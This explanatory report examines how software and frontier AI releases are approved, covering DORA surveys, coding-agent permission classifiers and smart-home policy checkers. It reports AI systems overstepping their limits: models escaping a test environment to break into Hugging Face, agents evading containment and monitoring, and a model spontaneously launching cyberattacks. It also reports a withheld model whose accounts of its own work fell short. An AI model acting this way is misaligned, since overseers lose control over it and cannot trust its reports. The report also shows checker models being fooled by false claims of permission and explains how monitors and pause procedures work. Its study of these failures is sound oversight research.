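Even if a company published its refusals and overrides, outsiders could not tell how good its approvals are. A gate can verify that a reviewer approved a particular version, but not that the reviewer would have noticed a serious fault in it. Researchers have surveyed software teams about their approval rules, and have shown dangerous requests to people and language models to count how many they approved. These studies concern ordinary software, coding agents and smart-home devices, so they apply to the release of AI models only by analogy.

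### The 2019 DORA survey

*Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), a report by Google's research group DORA, uses survey answers from almost 1,000 people who build and run software. It measures performance by how often a team deploys software, how long a change takes to reach production, how long the team takes to restore service after an incident, and the *change failure rate*, the share of changes that degrade the service and need a fix. DORA grouped the respondents statistically into low, medium, high and elite performers.

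Respondents whose organisations required an outside approver, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager, for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that this kind of approval was associated with a lower change failure rate. It did find support for the idea that approvals could raise the rate by slowing teams down, which leads them to save up changes and release them in larger, riskier batches.

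DORA recommended that a colleague on the same team review each change, with automated tests to catch errors early. DORA's respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers.

Outside approval is linked to low performance partly by definition, since waiting for a board lengthens the time a change takes to reach production. Low performance could also lead to outside approval, because organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, as DORA points out. Suppose 40 per cent of changes fail at companies with fragile systems and 10 per cent at companies with sturdy ones. Only the fragile companies set up boards, which prevent a quarter of their failures and lower their rate to 30 per cent. A survey would then find three times as many failures per change at companies with a board, even though every board reduced failures.

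The respondents also described their own teams, at a single point in time, and people can badly misjudge their own performance. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) cites a study by the AI evaluator METR in which AI tools slowed developers by 19 per cent, but the developers believed they had become 20 per cent more efficient. DORA found its 2019 respondents through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, so most of them probably already knew its recommended methods.

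*Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, also reports no correlation between outside approval and the change failure rate, in a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. Forsgren also led the DORA surveys, so the book does not independently confirm their results.

### The case for outside approval

Supporters of formal approval argue that it makes systems more stable, and note that it has been the norm for decades. Forrester, an analyst firm that wants the practice to modernise, accepts in its post *The New Change Management* that it has legitimate aims: coordinating teams, reducing risk and leaving an audit trail. The arguments for formal approval are stronger when a model decides who gets a loan or which patient a nurse sees first.

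An independent reviewer can be valuable even if the overall failure rate barely changes, because some mistakes are rare but very harmful. Suppose 1 in 200 of a bank's model changes would cause serious harm, such as wrongly refusing thousands of applicants, and a reviewer halves that to 1 in 400. Most people would think the reviewer was worth the money, but the overall failure rate would fall by only a quarter of a percentage point, which a team would struggle to notice.

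Another reason for independent review is conflict of interest. Dana's teammate may understand version 7 better than Ravi does, but if the whole team gets a bonus for launching by June, the teammate has a reason to overlook a weak fairness result. The teammate's approval would satisfy separation of duties, because a second person has reviewed the change, but it would not be independent. The Federal Reserve's call for independent challenge addresses this problem, as do safety boards at AI developers. The bank also has to answer to its regulators, whether or not independent validation improves its delivery figures.

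DORA's 2019 survey barely measures the harms that worry these supporters. It recorded the change failure rate in bands, the lowest of which ran from 0 to 15 per cent. The typical elite, high and medium performers all fell in that band. A team whose rate fell from 14 per cent to 1 per cent would stay in it, as would a team that eliminated its one disaster in 200 changes. The question also covered only changes that degraded the service and then needed a fix, so it could miss a loan model that unfairly refuses young applicants for years while answering every request promptly.

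The survey doesn't refute the case for independent review, but it doesn't show that change advisory boards work either. Team Topologies quotes a review of firms' change controls which found that these boards approved over 90 per cent of the major changes they considered, and that some rejected nothing in 2019. A high approval rate doesn't prove that review is weak, because a team that expects scrutiny may fix or withdraw a weak proposal before the meeting. A year without any rejections is harder to explain that way. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* suggests that people far removed from a change might not understand its implications, which could explain why some boards reject nothing. A model validator who spends a week testing version 7 is much better placed to judge it than a board that discusses it for ten minutes.

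The two camps are closer than they first appear. DORA's guidance, which still relies on the 2019 report, recommends scrutinizing risky changes more closely than others. The bank could have a teammate review a change to a log message and have Ravi review any change that affects who gets a loan.

### More code for the same reviewers

DORA's later surveys suggest that reviewers' work is getting harder. In 2024 it estimated that a 25 per cent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2 per cent increase in the instability of software delivery and a 1.5 per cent decrease in throughput. By 2025, greater AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability. DORA found no sign that AI adoption softened the harm from instability, although some argue that instability doesn't matter if teams can also fix things faster. These findings are also correlations from self-reports,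 and they don't show whether reviewers missed more faults or had more faulty changes to review.

In *Balancing AI tensions*, Baolin and Harvey describe an analysis of 1,110 written comments by Google engineers from the third quarter of 2025. Engineers repeatedly complained that an author can now produce a huge change in minutes, while the reviewer still has to check every line. Baolin and Harvey recommend keeping changes small and giving the author automated feedback before a person starts the review. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* includes the company's own 2026 measurements, which link AI use to a 441 per cent rise in the median time a pull request spends in review and a 242.7 per cent rise in incidents per pull request. Reviews could be taking longer because reviewers read more carefully, or equally because changes sit in a queue. Neither source counts the faults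 that reviewers missed.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) says that testing and change approval must scale with the volume of code. Human attention doesn't scale easily. If Ravi has 24 hours a month for reviews and Dana's team starts registering 12 versions a month instead of 4, his time for each version falls from six hours to two.

### Permission requests from coding agents

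Coding agents provide a more direct test, because they often ask for approval. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are presumably harmless, so these figures alone don't show that users approve too many.

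Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

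Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a *classifier*, a language model with instructions for spotting dangerous actions, decides instead of the user. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | **143** | **910** | **1,053** |

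The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the commands. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked but just 5 per cent of those it missed, so the two tended to miss the same commands. The bank should consider this before it raises the required number of approvals from one to two, because if both reviewers read the same summary of version 7, they may well miss the same fault.

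Anthropic was promoting auto mode when it published these results, and the testers were working in a test environment rather than on code they cared about. An engineer might look harder at a command that could delete her own team's database. But Anthropic's usage data suggest that many real users are tired of permission requests too. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks, and nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that let certain commands run without approval. Users of Kiro, the tool in the disputed Amazon outage, could form the same habits.

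Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they show that users read the plans. A release reviewer is likely to do better with one clear account of what changed since version 6 than with 60 separate checkboxes.

The bank could run a similar test on its own reviewers by occasionally submitting a version with a known fault, after adding its digest to a list of versions that the gate always refuses. Getting a precise estimate would take a long time. If Ravi caught 8 of 10 planted faults, his true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49 to 94 per cent.

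### What Anthropic's classifier misses

The classifier did worse in Anthropic's earlier article, missing 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had tried to do more than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. A quicker first stage on its own missed 6.6 per cent of the bad actions but blocked 8.5 per cent of the ordinary ones, so Anthropic accepted more misses to get far fewer interruptions.

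In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A gate that compares digests avoids this kind of mistake because the comparison requires no interpretation.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. Claude Code can edit files inside the project folder without a classifier check, on the grounds that people can review those edits later. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a far higher miss rate in a separate test on ambiguous requests, partly because these edits skip the classifier. If a pipeline automatically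 installs whatever is in that folder, an edit there can amount to a release.

Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### Language models as approvers

*Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can enforce a written policy exactly. The tasks involved smart-home devices, not model releases, and the researchers had disconnected the real devices. In the main test, one AI agent asked another to unlock the front door. The policy had seven conditions. The requesting agent needed a current permission in its own name that covered this door. A phone, camera or button had to have detected the resident within the last 30 seconds. The house could not be in vacation or lockdown mode.

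Zhan and colleagues created 60 situations in which the policy allowed the request and 60 in which one detail was wrong. They presented each wrong situation twice, once with the request alone and once with a false claim of permission added. In the strictest model-based setup, a separate *checker* read the policy, the recorded state of the house and the message, then answered "allow" or "deny". They tested four freely downloadable models, two of them both with and without *reasoning* (working through a problem before answering).

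| Checker | Unauthorised requests allowed | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 31B | 4.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 31B with reasoning | 2.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 7.5% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 27B with reasoning | 4.2% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 47.5% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.8% | 1.7% |
| Exact rules | 0% | 0% |

Two of the six checkers allowed more than 40 per cent of the unauthorised requests, and a third checker refused 40 per cent of the legitimate ones. The best checker did much better, but an attacker who can try repeatedly needs to get only one request through.

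The checkers wrongly accepted near misses, such as "Phone" in place of "phone", an extra space, or a sensor reading one or two seconds too old, three to five times as often as values that were plainly different. Treating "Phone" and "phone" as the same word is sensible in everyday conversation, but a gate should refuse a digest with even one wrong character.

Giving a model more information did not solve the problem. In another arrangement, the agent that controlled the lock had the full policy and could look up the state of the house. It still unlocked the door for 25 per cent of unauthorised requests, averaged over the six configurations. In 177 of the 183 times it did so, it had looked up the detail that should have stopped it.

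False claims of permission worked best on models that would otherwise have hesitated. With no policy, Mistral declined to act 58 of 60 times when given only a request, but it unlocked the door 53 of 60 times when the message also included a claim of permission. A release request containing "Ravi has already approved this" could have the same effect on a model that decides whether releases go ahead.

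The exact rules ran as ordinary code that compared the recorded values with the policy, without reading the message, and blocked any request with a missing value. On a live messaging system with five policies, the code blocked all 682 unauthorised requests and allowed all 150 legitimate ones, taking about a millisecond per request. The policy also defined which answers were correct, so these perfect scores are less impressive than they look. The experiment shows that models apply an exact policy unreliably, but it doesn't show whether the policy was wise. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that a badly written policy, a spoofed sensor or a dishonest administrator would still let a bad request through.

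The tested models were fairly small and compressed to run on local hardware, and larger models may do better. The same small models were surprisingly good at writing the rules in advance. The six configurations each turned five prose policies into exact rules. Of the 30 rule sets, 28 passed an automatic check at the first attempt, and the other two passed after one correction. Mistral had unlocked the door for 88 per cent of unauthorised requests when given the full policy, but all five of its rule sets passed the first time.

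But the models also complied all 12 times they were asked to loosen a policy for convenience. A program that compared the old and new rules blocked all 12 changes, because it allowed automatic updates only if they made the policy stricter. The bank could do the same, letting a model tighten the release policy but requiring the owner's approval to loosen it.

### Which conditions to put in rules

Exact rules work well for conditions that depend on recorded facts, where a near miss is still wrong, but judgement works better when someone has to interpret the facts or decide whether the record is missing something.

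| Condition for releasing version 7 | Exact rule | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The approval covers this version | Compare the digest and the requested move | None at release |
| The approver is entitled to approve | Check the role, and that the approver isn't an author | Decide who is independent enough to hold the role |
| The approval is current | Compare the expiry time and check for withdrawal | Decide how long an approval should last |
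| The model is accurate enough | Compare the score with the threshold | Set the threshold, and decide whether the test data resemble today's applicants |
| The model treats groups fairly | Compare the measured gap with the limit | Choose the groups and the limit, and look for harms that the test doesn't measure |
| An emergency justifies an override | Check the role, the time limit and the log entry | Decide whether the emergency is real |

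The bank can make most of the judgements in the table before anyone requests a release, when there is no deadline. For example, it can debate the fairness limit in January and apply it automatically in March. A program can compare digests and find expired approvals better than Ravi can, which leaves him his two hours to judge whether the test data still resemble the people now applying for loans.

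A language model can help by reading the whole change and pointing out what looks odd. It is safest to let the model hold a release for Ravi to review, but never count its "allow" as one of the required approvals. If the model misses a fault, the bank is no worse off than it would be without the model, unless Ravi starts skipping changes the model didn't flag.

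## How frontier AI developers gate their own models, and who checks them

Like the bank, frontier developers have to make some decisions by exact rules and others by judgement, but they know less about what their systems can do. A bad decision can also cause damage before any customer has seen the model. OpenAI published detailed accounts of its approvals and pauses in 2026, after its models broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. These accounts are first-hand but not independent, because OpenAI is describing its own decisions.

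### Who approves a move at OpenAI

OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it moves to external deployment. During training, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it is least certain then about the model's *alignment*, meaning whether the model acts as people intend. Once employees or customers use the model, safety depends more on its alignment. The reviewers must decide whether the protections together are enough, given what the model can do and access.

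OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on the most dangerous capabilities, divides the decision between three bodies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Under the gate rule, only the leadership's approval counts. This separates duties only weakly, because the same people are responsible for revenue and launch dates. They can also override the advisory group by rejecting its recommendations. Outsiders could learn a good deal about the group's influence from the number of recommendations rejected.

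OpenAI's November 2026 description of the stages is even looser. It says that determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which leaves open whether every move goes to the group or only the difficult ones, so software can't enforce the review as written.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. OpenAI can therefore violate the policy without moving a model to a new stage. If engineers discover that a model in research is more capable than they thought, the current work may no longer be allowed. A gate that checks only stage changes would not detect this, so somebody has to stop the work.

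A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company complies with Californian and EU law. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and covers internal deployment only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. If the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve a model for internal use or release, but it must record why, including foreseeable conditions under which the reasons might no longer hold. Recording these conditions is sensible because if the reasons assume that a model has no internet access, for example, connecting it to the internet should end the approval.

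The document also lists controls that limit who can reach the weights of unreleased models, including encryption, detailed logging and approval by more than one person. The list doesn't include a check that servers run only the approved version, but OpenAI says the list is incomplete.

Several senior officers, the advisory group and the leadership can propose changes to this document. The legal department runs the process, and the board committee sees material changes. OpenAI publishes those changes with its reasons within 30 days, so for up to a month an outsider could be judging a release by outdated rules.

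Under its incident response plan for breaches, OpenAI accepts reports from automated monitors, employees, users, regulators and the press. Staff then determine whether the law requires a report to the authorities. If OpenAI finds that it has departed from the parts of the framework that implement the EU's code of practice, it must write a plan to correct the departure.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

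METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares developers' safety policies, which commonly include conditions for halting development, set times for testing, and some form of internal and external oversight. Who gives approval varies by developer. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, since revised, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision together, and staff could report breaches to that officer anonymously. Google DeepMind announced in September 2025 that it would extend its safety reviews from public launches to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

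According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic announced an experimental delay on 30 November 2026. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

This rule restricts how the model is used, which is harder to enforce than a restriction on where it runs. The same employees might be allowed to run the new model for safety tests, and it is hard to build a gate that separates safety tests from capabilities experiments. The bank has the same problem with loan officers who consult staging scores. Anthropic could grant access by project, so that capabilities teams have no credentials for the model until day 15, but a researcher who works on both safety and capabilities projects could still get around that. The waiting period also gives reviewers time but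 doesn't require anyone to do a review.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) summarises a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the law to go further and require companies to assess risks before each new training run and before internal use, as well as before release. OpenAI's reviews come at the end of a stage, so a gate before training would be new to its published scheme.

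### GPT-5.3-Codex and a condition with two readings

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, read the framework as requiring extra safeguards at that level against the model itself behaving deceptively or undermining oversight, and accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them. OpenAI denied breaking the framework. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the extra safeguards for models that combine High cyber capability with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

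The two readings lead to different gates:

| | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| When the framework requires the extra safeguards | High cyber capability | High cyber capability and long-range autonomy |
| Decision on a model with the first property only, without the extra safeguards | Refuse | Allow |

Either rule takes one line of code. The gate could check every digest, signature and role correctly and still give the wrong answer if whoever wrote that line misread the framework. Access control can protect the line from tampering and record who wrote it, but it can't determine how the framework was meant to be read.

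OpenAI's reading would also make the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, a property that the company could not yet measure well. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the framework, listed it as a research category for which OpenAI was still developing threat models and advanced tests. A fail-closed gate would assume that the model had the property until a test showed otherwise. Similarly, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. But a company that assumed the worst about every property it couldn't measure would release very little.

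OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by settling how to interpret the policy before any model's release depended on it. Someone with no stake in the launch could have chosen the interpretation and recorded it as a new version of the policy. Instead, OpenAI had to explain its intention after the model was out, when even a true explanation looks self-serving.

### An internal model paused and restored

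The long-task model that OpenAI paused in 2026 already had approval for limited internal use, so the transition was authorised. The approvers had the wrong evidence because the existing tests were designed for shorter tasks. In 2026, OpenAI reported several cases in which models worked around safeguards meant to contain or monitor them.

OpenAI made four changes before restoring access. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to follow instructions better over long sessions, and gave users a clearer view of what the model had done. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because steps that are acceptable individually can together produce a result nobody would approve. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user.

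OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. OpenAI restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

The replay is reasonable evidence that the safeguards improved, but it probably makes them look better than they are. OpenAI had used failures like these to design the safeguards, so the replay is weaker evidence about new kinds of failure. The model also doesn't repeat the same misbehaviour in every replay, so a run without incident may mean only that the model didn't attempt it. OpenAI gave no counts, and readers can't check its severity ratings.

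After a pause, the user decides whether to continue the session, which has the same weakness as Kiro's permission requests. For serious alerts, a colleague's approval would be a stronger check.

### After the Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that models it was testing in an isolated environment had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's first response was to pause models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, and to examine each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence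 of alignment from smaller runs.

A second reason for the slowdown was Astra, an upcoming model. On 7 August OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Astra had not changed stage, but the Critical rule had made the conditions for keeping it in research stricter. Eleven days later, many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

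The incident also showed that OpenAI had not monitored every run in which a model used tools, which fell short of complete mediation. It had concentrated on the activities it considered riskiest, mainly internal deployments and frontier training runs. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for its more capable models. It estimates that this takes computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored models use.

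Under the new procedure, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring detects a concern. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The procedure therefore defaults to a pause, as a fail-closed gate does, but relies on people to carry it out.

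The last step is automatic. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system is designed to stop the models' output if it fails. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so according to IT之家 it doesn't rely on each research team to build its own off switch. Even if everyone meets their targets, the whole process could take just over an hour, nearly all of it spent raising the alert and deciding what to do.

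These measures did not prevent another incident. On 20 September a research model in training gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company says the pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard.

OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on 29 September. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they include thresholds that block a run, automatic pauses, and storage that prevents later changes to transcripts of an agent's actions. OpenAI also recommends *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, but calls them "an aspirational north star". The guidelines cover only training, so they set no requirements for the evidence a model needs to enter internal deployment.

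### One Astra model released and another withheld

OpenAI did release GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI says that it first strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions, whether a user or the model itself initiated them, and secured its internal development with stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints. (A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model's weights during training.)

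On 28 September, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". She also cited how the model reported its work to users, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026).

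The refusal is better evidence than a written policy, because it came at an awkward time and meant giving up a model that was better than its predecessors in some respects. It shows that OpenAI's process can stop a release, but not how often it does, or whether software would have stopped an employee who tried to release the model anyway. Employees may also still have access to a model that is withheld from customers.

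The UK government's AI Security Institute published a study the same day on the version OpenAI had released. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra spontaneously carried out cyberattacks significantly more often than two of its predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its own rules, which don't require each model to do better than the last on every test. But it shows why outsiders want to see the threshold as well as the decision. OpenAI passed one Astra model and failed the next, and outsiders can't tell how far apart the two were without the test scores.

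### Warnings from former employees

In September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. The company named the first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired objected that the terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes three researchers whom OpenAI fired. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described seeing outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access during Balesni's last week at the company. Balesni asked colleagues why these talks were happening at all, given Altman's promise, and "Nobody had a good answer". All three researchers had worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's ostensible reason for firing them was that they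 had improperly shared information in an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the firings were fair, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

OpenAI says its protocols balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments. It offers assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, checkpoints, training data and conversations with staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's own announcement supports part of the complaint from people who have just lost their jobs and may have a grievance. In a footnote, OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed.

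### What the four assessors can see

| Assessor | Subject | Length | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months | OpenAI chooses which staff it meets and may withhold some information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not fixed in the announcement | Covers one run; a broader study of monitoring still needs agreement |
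| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Ongoing | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These questions are useful, but Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An assessor could conclude that a model is well behaved without learning whether anyone approved its internal deployment. Transluce's planned second study comes closest to such a check because it would include information on how test results inform release decisions.

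Apollo's publication terms are fairly good. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, much as a good audit log records refused requests.

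More access would not solve every problem. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the earlier investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which two METR staff members and a third researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Mother Jones is not a neutral source, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the researchers reported these limits themselves.

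### Internal auditors

A company can also have permanent staff check its gates. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues proposed an internal audit function whose auditors would confirm that the version a company evaluated is the version it deployed. Auditors could compare the digest in the test report with that of the running model, which would reveal any training done after the tests. Readers of the published results cannot detect such training.

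Internal auditors can see confidential systems without a long negotiation, and they stay after a pilot ends. In most large companies they report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they check. At OpenAI, such auditors could have told the directors about Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India even if Altman did not mention it. But they are still employees, and outsiders learn their findings only if the company publishes them.

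### Filing a digest before internal use

Anna Wang proposed in November 2026 that developers submit a checkpoint's digest to an auditor before using the checkpoint internally. The digest commits the developer to one exact file at a known time without revealing anything useful about the weights.

Suppose a developer files a digest on 1 March and opens the model to employees two days later. In June, the auditor obtains a list of the digests that the servers loaded that spring. If the filed digest appears both in that list and in the safety tests, employees used the version that the company tested. If the list includes a digest that the developer never filed, somebody used a version outside the procedure. Filing could also make a waiting period easier to check. The filing proves that the checkpoint existed by 1 March. If project records show it in use for capabilities research on 10 March, the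 developer can claim that a 14-day wait had ended only if training finished at least 14 days before that use.

This works only if the auditor can trust the list from the servers. A developer could use an unfiled checkpoint and leave it off the list, and every digest the auditor checked would still match. The auditor needs either direct access to the servers or a log that the developer's engineers can't edit.

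The rule also faces practical objections. A model in training changes constantly, and researchers may try many checkpoints in a day. Filing a digest takes little effort, but the rule has to define "internal use". Including every brief experiment would send the auditor thousands of unneeded filings, while starting only when a model is opened to the whole company may leave out the riskiest early work. Quantised copies also have their own digests. Much of the new protection for the paused long-task model was in a separate monitor, so a digest of the weights alone would not show whether the monitor was on.

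Filing preserves evidence for a later investigation, but someone must have the authority to start one. It also doesn't show the auditor whether a model is dangerous.

### State laws and the California lawsuit

Two US states have given their governments part of that authority. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls it the first US law to regulate developers of frontier models. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they review risks and safeguards when they decide to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law therefore covers both steps for which OpenAI requires a review, but it lets each company choose its own approvers and standards.

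The wording of OpenAI's framework mattered so much in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute because a developer that departs from its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law gives companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to write them vaguely. A company that promises a signed approval for every internal deployment takes on more legal risk than one that says its decisions "may be reviewed".

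SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape control in a way that materially increases such a risk. If an employee released a model without approval and nothing went wrong, the company would probably not have to report it. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

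California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on the day the company announced the four assessors. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping the test environment, and calls the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has worked extensively to understand and address the problem.

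No court has ruled on these claims. According to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report, Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the alleged conduct. If the case proceeds, the state could demand internal records of who approved the tests and who saw the alerts. None of the four assessors has been assigned to examine those records.
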